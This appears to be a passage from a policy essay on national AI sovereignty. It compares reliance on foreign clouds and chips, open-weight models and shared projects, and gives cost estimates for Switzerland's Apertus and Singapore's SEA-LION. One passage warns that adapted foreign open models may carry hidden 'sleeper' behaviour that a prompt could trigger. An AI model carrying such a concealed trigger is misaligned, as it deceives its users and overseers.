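Nvidia supplies chips to 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those, or about half of the total, involve an American company. The index concludes that national data centres built to escape American clouds only shift the exposure "from one layer of the U.S. tech stack to another".

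Relying on foreign chips and relying on a foreign cloud carry different risks. If Washington refused a country new chips, the ones already in its data centre would keep working, and the country would have perhaps a few years to find others. If an American company stopped serving its cloud customers, their systems would stop the same day. Dependence on chips bought from abroad is therefore easier to manage than dependence on chips rented from an American cloud.

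American cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to reassure foreign governments. Chatham House notes that many governments worry about the CLOUD Act, a 2018 law under which US authorities can compel American companies to provide access to data. In response, Microsoft lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud, so that the company can't read the data it stores. This keeps the data secret, but it doesn't keep the service running if access is restricted.

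Microsoft and Amazon have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that the services remain exposed to American law. The promise has some value because a court might delay such an order. But the directive to Anthropic took effect immediately, and the company chose to comply while disputing it.

In a second arrangement, a local company runs the American provider's cloud technology. Local staff could probably keep it running for a while if the provider withdrew, but they would presumably stop receiving updates and repairs.

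CSET reports that Chinese companies such as Zhipu AI offer foreign governments models installed on local machines. A government that bought one would be safe from a US order restricting access, but would depend on China in much the same way.

### Why a downloaded model is hard to take away, and how it ages

A government that has copied an open-weight model to its own computers can run it without contacting the developer, who cannot switch it off. If Fable 5 had been an open-weight model, the June order could have stopped American websites from offering it but could not have recalled the copies already abroad. The developer could still sue a user who broke the licence, but a lawsuit is much slower and more public than closing an account.

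Chatham House therefore considers foreign open models much better to rely on than foreign proprietary ones, but it points out that a country using them is still dependent, because a downloaded model stays the same while others improve.

How quickly that matters depends on the task. Icelandic grammar will barely change in five years, so a model that writes good Icelandic now will still do so. The model's knowledge of laws and public services goes out of date sooner, but the government can supply current documents through retrieval. Skills such as programming and using other software lose their value fastest, because users compare them with the latest commercial assistant. In cybersecurity, an old model may be nearly useless against attackers with a new one.

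A country that wants newer skills in its national model needs a newer base model, and some of the companies that supplied earlier ones are now keeping new models closed. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, confirmed that the company's Muse Spark model was "not suitable for open sourcing" in its current form after internal safety reviews. *Against Comparative Advantage* notes that Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed. The essay argues that this will continue because frontier models cost billions of dollars to develop, and companies can't easily recover the money from models they give away. It predicts that American companies will keep releasing open models that are weaker than their commercial ones, as Google does with Gemma.

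However, Axios reported at the end of June that Chinese companies were still publishing open-weight models that rivalled Claude Opus 4.8, the model Anthropic now uses to answer requests that Fable 5's filters block. An adapted open model can therefore perform nearly as well as the model commercial customers had shortly before. The best of these open models are Chinese, which is a problem for Western governments. Adapted versions may keep their political refusals, and the essay warns of hidden "sleeper" behaviour that a particular prompt could trigger and that researchers still can't reliably detect.

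The essay concludes that middle-sized countries should train their own models as an "always-on fallback" and keep buying access to frontier models for everything else. It supports this with the history of South Korean steel. In 1969 the World Bank judged that the country had no comparative advantage in steelmaking, but by 1981 the Bank called the Korean company POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer.

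The comparison is weaker than it looks because POSCO caught up with the leading producers, while the essay accepts that its proposed models wouldn't compete with the leading ones. A country also doesn't have to train a fallback from scratch, since a downloaded model works just as well when the connection fails. The better reason to train one, as in India, is to insure against good open models no longer being released. The essay also argues that a credible alternative gives a country more bargaining power with American labs, which is plausible even if the country rarely uses that alternative.

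### Comparing the remedies

Governments have several ways to limit the damage from a cut-off, and each protects against a different kind.

| Remedy | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Several foreign suppliers | One company's price rise, outage or withdrawal | An order that covers all labs in one country |
| A lab's own model hosted locally | Data leaving the country, a broken connection | The end of the contract, or an order to the lab |
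| Contract terms | Sudden price rises, short notice of retirement | Government orders, which override contracts |
| A downloaded open-weight model | Withdrawal of that version by anyone | Ageing, and the supply of chips |
| A shared project with other countries | Dependence on a foreign base model, and high costs for each member | Delay, disagreement and the supply of chips |

On 26 June, both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were unavailable to almost everyone. A government with accounts at Anthropic and OpenAI would have kept its services running on their older models, but it couldn't have replaced one restricted frontier model with the other. Adding a supplier from outside the United States, such as Mistral, would spread the risk further. A government can switch quickly only if it has its own tests and glossaries ready. Iceland's test sets, which are useful to OpenAI, could also help Icelandic officials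 choose a replacement within days.

OpenAI offers to run its models inside the UAE, and a government that buys this service keeps its data in the country. But the June order applied to foreign people as well as foreign places. A similar order would probably restrict access to a copy in Abu Dhabi as much as to one in California, unless the customer held the weights and could run them without the lab.

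A contract can set a price ceiling and a notice period, and require the lab to keep an old version available until the customer has tested the new one. A good time for a government to ask for these terms is before it hands over data, while it still has something the lab wants. A contract would not have kept Fable 5 running during the June shutdown, but it could require a lab to offer its next best model at once and refund the difference in price. After the shutdown, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to check how deeply they had built AI models into their systems and to plan for continuity.

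The OECD AI policy website article *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?* proposes that countries train models together and run them separately. It compares training a model to writing a book, which costs the same however many people read it, and running the model to printing copies. Each country would keep its own copy of the model, so no partner could withdraw it from the others.

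The article argues that the resources exist. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000 chips, and the EU plans five centres with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. A French agency and the University of Bristol are working on ways to train one model at several sites without moving each country's data.

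But according to the article, Europe has only 5% of the world's AI computing power, while American companies have nearly three-quarters, and most of the new centres will presumably use American chips. The weak results of Europe's shared EuroLLM models suggest that money and computing power may not be enough either.

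## What each route costs, and who uses the result

Switzerland used about 6 million chip-hours to train Apertus, its 70-billion-parameter model, from scratch. A chip-hour is one AI chip running for an hour. Singapore used about 76,000 to adapt a Llama model of the same size into SEA-LION v3, part of its family of models for Southeast Asian languages. The Swiss route took nearly 80 times as much computing. Both projects received public money, and their developers have described the work in unusual detail, but neither team appears to have published a full budget, so the costs have to be estimated.

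### The price of training and adapting

The two teams used different chips, and Switzerland owned its own, so the table below prices every chip hour at $3, as if both teams had rented Nvidia H100s. *Polyglot-Lion* (2026), a paper on speech recognition for Singapore, puts 6,144 H100 hours at $18,862, or $3.07 an hour. Figures that Lu and colleagues collected for DeepSeek V3 and the American model Olmo 3.1 work out to $2 an hour. At that rate, the table's computing costs would be a third lower.

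The final training run accounts for only part of the computing a team uses, because the team first tests data mixtures and settings on smaller runs. Lu and colleagues cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that development takes 1.2 to 4 times the computing of the final run.

The staff costs are assumptions. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on the model's latest version, lists a core team of 23 and three leads, and more than 90 other contributors. The table includes those 26 people for two years, and ten people for one year to adapt a model, at $150,000 per person per year. It also includes one server with eight H100s for a year, enough for a modest public service.

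| Cost | Training from scratch (Apertus-70B) | Adapting an open-weight model (SEA-LION v3) |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $18 million | $0.23 million |
| All development computing | $22–72 million | $0.27–0.91 million |
| Staff | $7.8 million | $1.5 million |
| One server for a year | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Total, including all development computing | $30–80 million | $2.0–2.6 million |

Computing is the biggest cost of training a model, and staff is the biggest cost of adapting one. The top of the cost range for Apertus may be too high. EPFL, one of the two universities that lead the project, reports in *Apertus* that the national supercomputing centre invested over 10 million chip-hours in the language model and in research on more specialised ones, about 1.7 times the chip-hours used in the final run.

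The figure for adapting a model is more likely to be too low. Thomson Reuters' whole project cost roughly 90 times as much as its final run. A government that wants a polished assistant would probably have to spend more than Singapore's computing bill.

Switzerland had already bought the machine it used for the final run, so it didn't pay $18 million in cash. *Apertus* (2025), the report on the first version, puts the electricity at about 5 gigawatt-hours, which would cost $750,000 at an assumed 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. The run used about 6% of the annual capacity of the machine's 11,000 chips, and other scientists could have used that time. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads Apertus's user community, acknowledges a debate about this in Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (2026).

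Singapore needed relatively few chip-hours because Meta had already done most of the work. Lu and colleagues put the training of Llama 3 70B at about 6.4 million chip-hours, slightly more than Apertus took. Without an existing model to build on, even a small model takes a lot of computing. France's Lucie, with 7 billion parameters, used 574,564 chip-hours, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026). That is more than seven times what Singapore used for a model ten times the size.

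Adapting a model costs about $2 million, roughly what the steering group proposed for a year of Iceland's language programme. But a country that adapts a model also needs data. AI Singapore, the national programme behind SEA-LION, had to interview people in the field about subjects such as rural farming because it couldn't find the material online. Lawsuits over AI training had also led data owners to expect higher prices. A country that pays for both data and adaptation might therefore spend $4–5 million a year. If it only supplies data, a foreign lab pays for the computing, but the country gets no control over the model.

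### Running costs and replacement

For a service with few users, buying access to a model is much cheaper than running one. A city chatbot that looks up official documents might send the model 5,000 tokens per conversation and get 500 back. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so each conversation would cost 6 cents. The server in the table costs about $210,000 a year, which would pay for 3.5 million such conversations.

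Few city chatbots are that busy. Liip's *Apertus after 8 months* (2026), a blog post by a Zurich digital agency, reports just over 39,000 conversations in eight months on the main version of its assistant for the city. At 6 cents each, those conversations would have cost about $2,300. A government can also pay a local company per use of an open model, as Liip does with Apertus, so it doesn't need its own server until it has many users or very sensitive data.

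Replacing the model is a larger, recurring expense. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, continued the training of the original models and added images, audio and longer documents. Xu and colleagues report about 2 million chip-hours for the continued pre-training, which would cost $6 million at the rental price. The project's total allocation was 9 million hours. The Apertus team told the IT company ti&m in an interview that it planned to release a new version twice a year. Even one upgrade a year on this scale would cost several times as much as Iceland's programme.

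Adaptation is much cheaper to repeat. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026) describes how AI Singapore adapted two of Nvidia's open Nemotron 3 models. Continued pre-training of the larger, 120-billion-parameter model took 187 hours on 32 chips, and post-training took another 24 hours on about 112 chips. The total was roughly 8,700 chip-hours, or $26,000.

The model's average score on SEA-HELM, a set of tests in seven Southeast Asian languages, rose from 49.3 to 63.4. In Burmese it rose from 5.0 to 31.4, and in Tamil from 21.8 to 56.4. The baseline is Nvidia's original model, so the gains show that cheap adaptation works, but not how the adapted model compares with Gemini or GPT.

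AI Singapore kept Nvidia's vocabulary, which raises running costs. Text in Khmer, Lao and Tamil takes about five times as many tokens with the smaller model's vocabulary as with that of an earlier SEA-LION. The government saves money on training but pays for more computing every time someone uses the model in those languages.

### Why Singapore stopped training from scratch

Singapore decided to build a language model in late 2022, around the time OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lu and colleagues say the main aim was to learn how to build one, and that worries about sending sensitive material to foreign services came second. The first SEA-LION models, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, were a proof of concept.

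Copyright was another reason to train a model from scratch. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Computer Weekly that his team had used only non-copyrighted data, and it avoided adapting Llama 2 because Meta hadn't disclosed that model's data sources. Training the 3-billion-parameter version took 14 days on 256 chips, or 86,000 chip-hours. That is more than the later 70-billion-parameter adaptation took, although the adaptation used newer, faster chips.

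The team switched to adapting open models for the second version partly because licences had become looser and partly because leading models were training on far more text than a government team could legally collect. AI Singapore adapted an 8-billion-parameter model first, then a 70-billion-parameter one. Using Llama meant giving up some of its original caution, because Llama's developers still don't publish their training data.

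Organisations in the region found large models expensive to run and then asked for smaller ones, so AI Singapore cut the fourth version to 27 billion parameters. It also decided that it didn't need to compete with the most advanced models while other developers kept improving open ones. The return to a larger size with the 120-billion-parameter model of September 2026 partly reflects a change in technology, since that model uses only 12 billion of its parameters for each token.

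Adapting models has also let Singapore change suppliers. *Alibaba and Huawei muscle into Singapore's AI market* (Ho, 2026) reports that SEA-LION swapped Llama for Alibaba's Qwen. AI Singapore has since used Nvidia's models, and it has also adapted Apertus. Teo told Swissinfo that he chose Apertus because researchers sometimes need to know exactly what data a model was trained on. *OpenSeal* (2026) notes that two other Southeast Asian models, Sailor 2 and SeaLLM 3, also began as open-weight models from elsewhere.

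### Why Switzerland trained from scratch

Switzerland built its own model more because of its new supercomputer and the rights of data owners than because of language. The team used only openly available data and left out material with restrictive licences. If website owners objected to the use of their pages, the team also excluded older copies. A team adapting Llama or Qwen could not do this, because those models' training data are secret.

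The results so far only partly support the team's hope that responsible development needn't make a model much worse. Apertus 1.5 scored 70.1 on a test of using software tools, up from 58.0 for the first version and 1.5 points behind Meta's Llama 3.3. But Llama 3.3 came out in 2024, and Swissinfo reports that Apertus is still well behind open-weight models of similar size in programming, mathematics and reasoning. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch. Teo and Artificialy both attribute some of the gap to data that a fully open project can't use.

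Other countries also benefit from this spending. Singapore adapted Apertus without paying for its training, as it had with Llama. This is good for the world, but a finance minister might reasonably ask why Switzerland should pay for it.

### Who uses the national models

Swissinfo reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads after a year, and that Lavrovsky knew of at least 70 organisations using it and more than 100 adapted versions. Downloads are a poor measure of use, because one developer can download a model many times and a single copy can serve thousands of people. The Apertus team doesn't appear to have a count of users.

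The best-documented government use of Apertus is in Ticino, an Italian-speaking canton. According to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*, the canton's computing centre installed a translation tool that runs on the model and keeps confidential documents inside the administration. The migration office benefits most because it handles personal papers in many languages. Bajour, an online news outlet in Basel, uses Apertus to prepare its newsletter and search transcripts of the cantonal parliament.

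Liip's city assistant in Zurich allows a rare direct comparison between Apertus and a commercial model. Its main site runs OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini, and a separate site for open models ran Apertus for the same eight months. Both used the same search system and official documents. The main site had over 39,000 conversations and the Apertus site had 3,400. This doesn't prove that people preferred OpenAI's model, because the Apertus site was an alternative to the main service.

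Liip judged similar shares of answers from Apertus (82%) and GPT-4o-mini (81%) acceptable, but it rated only 55% of Apertus's answers good, compared with 72% of GPT-4o-mini's. Apertus was also less faithful to the documents it was given, scoring 0.50 against 0.79. Liip is a partner in events that promote Apertus, so it had no reason to exaggerate these weaknesses. GPT-4o-mini was never a frontier model, and the gap between Apertus and a current frontier model would probably be wider. Josef Kruckenberg of Liip told Swissinfo that version 1.5 of Apertus had narrowed the gap but still trailed on faithfulness, and that his company hadn't used Apertus in any client project.

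More evidence about ordinary users may come from Proton, the Swiss company behind the assistant Lumo. In September 2026 it agreed to pass users' voluntary feedback to the Apertus researchers, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026).

Mongolia is one of the few countries with a user count for a local model. Catherine Thorbecke, a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in the Taipei Times in 2025 that Egune AI had about 20,000 daily users there, while ChatGPT had around 700 million weekly users worldwide. At the global average rate, about 300,000 Mongolians would have used ChatGPT each week, though the real number could be much higher or lower. OpenAI has since reported 1.2 billion weekly users.

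No comparable figures seem to exist for Switzerland, Singapore, Sweden or the Gulf states. OpenAI and Google mostly publish worldwide totals, while developers of national models publish downloads or lists of partners. Governments could partly fill this gap by requiring publicly funded services to publish their monthly users and conversations. The available evidence all suggests that foreign models are more widely used. Swedes mainly use foreign commercial systems, Abu Dhabi is putting OpenAI's models into its permit offices, and Lu and colleagues cite a survey in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had 88% of the market for business access to language models.

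### The buy-or-build framework

In their framework for governments, Lu and colleagues begin with what the government wants the model to do and whether people would choose to use it. They then compare the options on seven dimensions:

- sovereignty, including who sets the model's values and whether it would keep working in a crisis
- privacy, safety and security
- cost
- effects on the economy and the country's position in its region
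- skilled people, chips and energy
- fit with the country's languages, culture and law
- how costs and abilities change over time

The most distinctive idea in Lu and colleagues' last dimension is "capability debt". Teams learn to train models by training them and making mistakes, so a country that waits may find it harder to catch up even as computing gets cheaper. Their remedy is to spend a little early on small training runs, national test sets and prototype infrastructure, which keeps the option of building open without committing the country to it. They also suggest agreeing in advance on events that would reopen the decision, such as a vendor's price rise or a big improvement in open models.

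Singapore's history makes the idea plausible. Its first 3-billion-parameter model would have cost about $260,000 even at the H100 price, and the programme later adapted much larger models. But neither Singapore's experience nor Sweden's with GPT-SW3 shows that training from scratch taught more than adaptation would have. Skills are also lost when staff leave, and Lu and colleagues themselves warn that losing one lead engineer can delay a frontier project by months or years. A single pilot is therefore worth little unless the government has more work for the team afterwards. Test sets are a safer early purchase because they are useful on every route.

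### Testing the framework on Iceland and India

Iceland has about 350,000 speakers, so the estimated $30–80 million for training a model from scratch comes to $86–229 per speaker. Adapting an existing model costs $6–7 per speaker. A project like Apertus would also need most of Iceland's few experts. The best foreign models already handle Icelandic fairly well, so language fit is a weaker reason to build a model than it used to be. Privacy is still a good reason to run an adapted open-weight model for health or court records, and Iceland could buy a foreign service for everything else.

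That is sensible advice, but the framework doesn't cover what Iceland did, which was to give data to a foreign lab. A government that used only this framework might miss the cheapest way to improve the product its citizens already use.

Cost rules out very little for India, where an $80 million model comes to 6 cents a person. India also has many engineers, a national identity system it won't want to connect to a foreign service, and 22 official languages to spread the cost across. Almost every dimension of the framework favours building something. The framework is less helpful on whether India should train a model from scratch or adapt an existing one, which is what Nilekani and the builders disagreed about. That depends on how likely foreign companies are to stop releasing good open models, which the framework gives no way to estimate.

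Lu and colleagues don't assign weights to the dimensions of their framework, so two ministers could agree on every fact and reach opposite decisions because one cares more about control and the other about cost. The researchers openly say there is no single right answer. That is reasonable, but it means a government can use the framework to justify a choice it has already made.

Lu and colleagues' advice on budgets is too crude to be useful. They suggest using the market value of companies that have built comparable models as a rough guide to the money required, though they warn that a company's value reflects much more than its model. Sarvam's market value, for example, is more than 50 times what it spent on computing to train its large model.

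Several of Lu's co-authors have a stake in the subject. William Tjhi and Mohan Kankanhalli work at AI Singapore, and Antoine Bosselut co-leads Apertus. Two more people from AI Singapore, including Teo, reviewed the paper. Lu and colleagues disclose their involvement in both projects, and some of their advice runs against their interests. They call full pre-training "extremely costly" and recommend that teams with limited means adapt an open model. They also describe the failure of New York City's legal chatbot, which cost over $600,000 before the city shut it down for giving unreliable advice. But their account of capability debt gives governments a reason to fund projects like their own, and they offer no measurements to support it.

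### The case for funding use instead

The Boston Consulting Group (BCG) argues that most countries trying to build national language models will fail. According to TechRadar's *Countries building national LLMs for ‘AI sovereignty’ are ‘doomed,’ analyst says*, the firm's report calls full AI sovereignty largely an illusion and recommends South Korea's vouchers, which pay small and medium-sized businesses to adopt AI tools from approved vendors. Some versions pay up to $140,000 per business. Korean officials say that broader programmes of this kind have reached 127,000 businesses. BCG earns money advising organisations on such projects, so it also has a financial interest.

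Thorbecke makes a similar case from economic history. She argues that the countries that gain most from a new technology are often those that use it best, not those that invent it, so governments should pay for tools in health care, finance and public services. She thinks where an AI model was trained matters less if a country can run it locally. *We Must Help Countries Resist the Sovereign Generative AI Trap* (Vota, 2025) applies this argument to poorer countries and estimates that perhaps 10% of uses need a model under national control. Vota's telemedicine organisation, Intelehealth, halved the time to diagnosis with general models adapted to local conditions.

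Vota's cost figures are less persuasive. He compares national budgets with the more than $100 billion that four American companies spent on AI and cloud infrastructure in six months of 2024, but not every country wants to match those companies. Imanol Schlag, who helps lead Apertus, says in EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* that the project "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" and describes it as a trustworthy foundation for others to build on. Lavrovsky likewise told Swissinfo that the team hadn't designed Apertus to rival ChatGPT.

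The critics and the builders disagree less than their language suggests. Vota and Thorbecke both support running or adapting open models locally, which is most of what Singapore now does. They object mainly to training from scratch, and the builders' best reply is that it supports skills and research. *Compliant by design*, from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), emphasises that students at the two universities can work on a modern model during their studies. That benefit is real, but a science budget should pay for it, and it doesn't show that the model is useful to the public.

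Vouchers aren't cheap either. Apertus's final training run would cost $18 million at rental prices, enough for about 130 Korean vouchers at the maximum rate. The cost of Singapore's adaptation would cover one or two. The number of businesses reached doesn't show how much they gained, so a fair comparison would need to measure what firms did with the tools and how many people use the national models.

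Vouchers also depend on the tools on sale already working in the buyer's language. They do in Korean, but much less so in some smaller languages. Badral Sanlig, the founder of Egune AI, told Thorbecke that he built a Mongolian model because foreign chatbots struggled with the language and "nobody helps us, because our market is too small". His first model wrote good poetry but had almost no knowledge of the world. By 2025 he had a much larger model and was still trying to make a profit.
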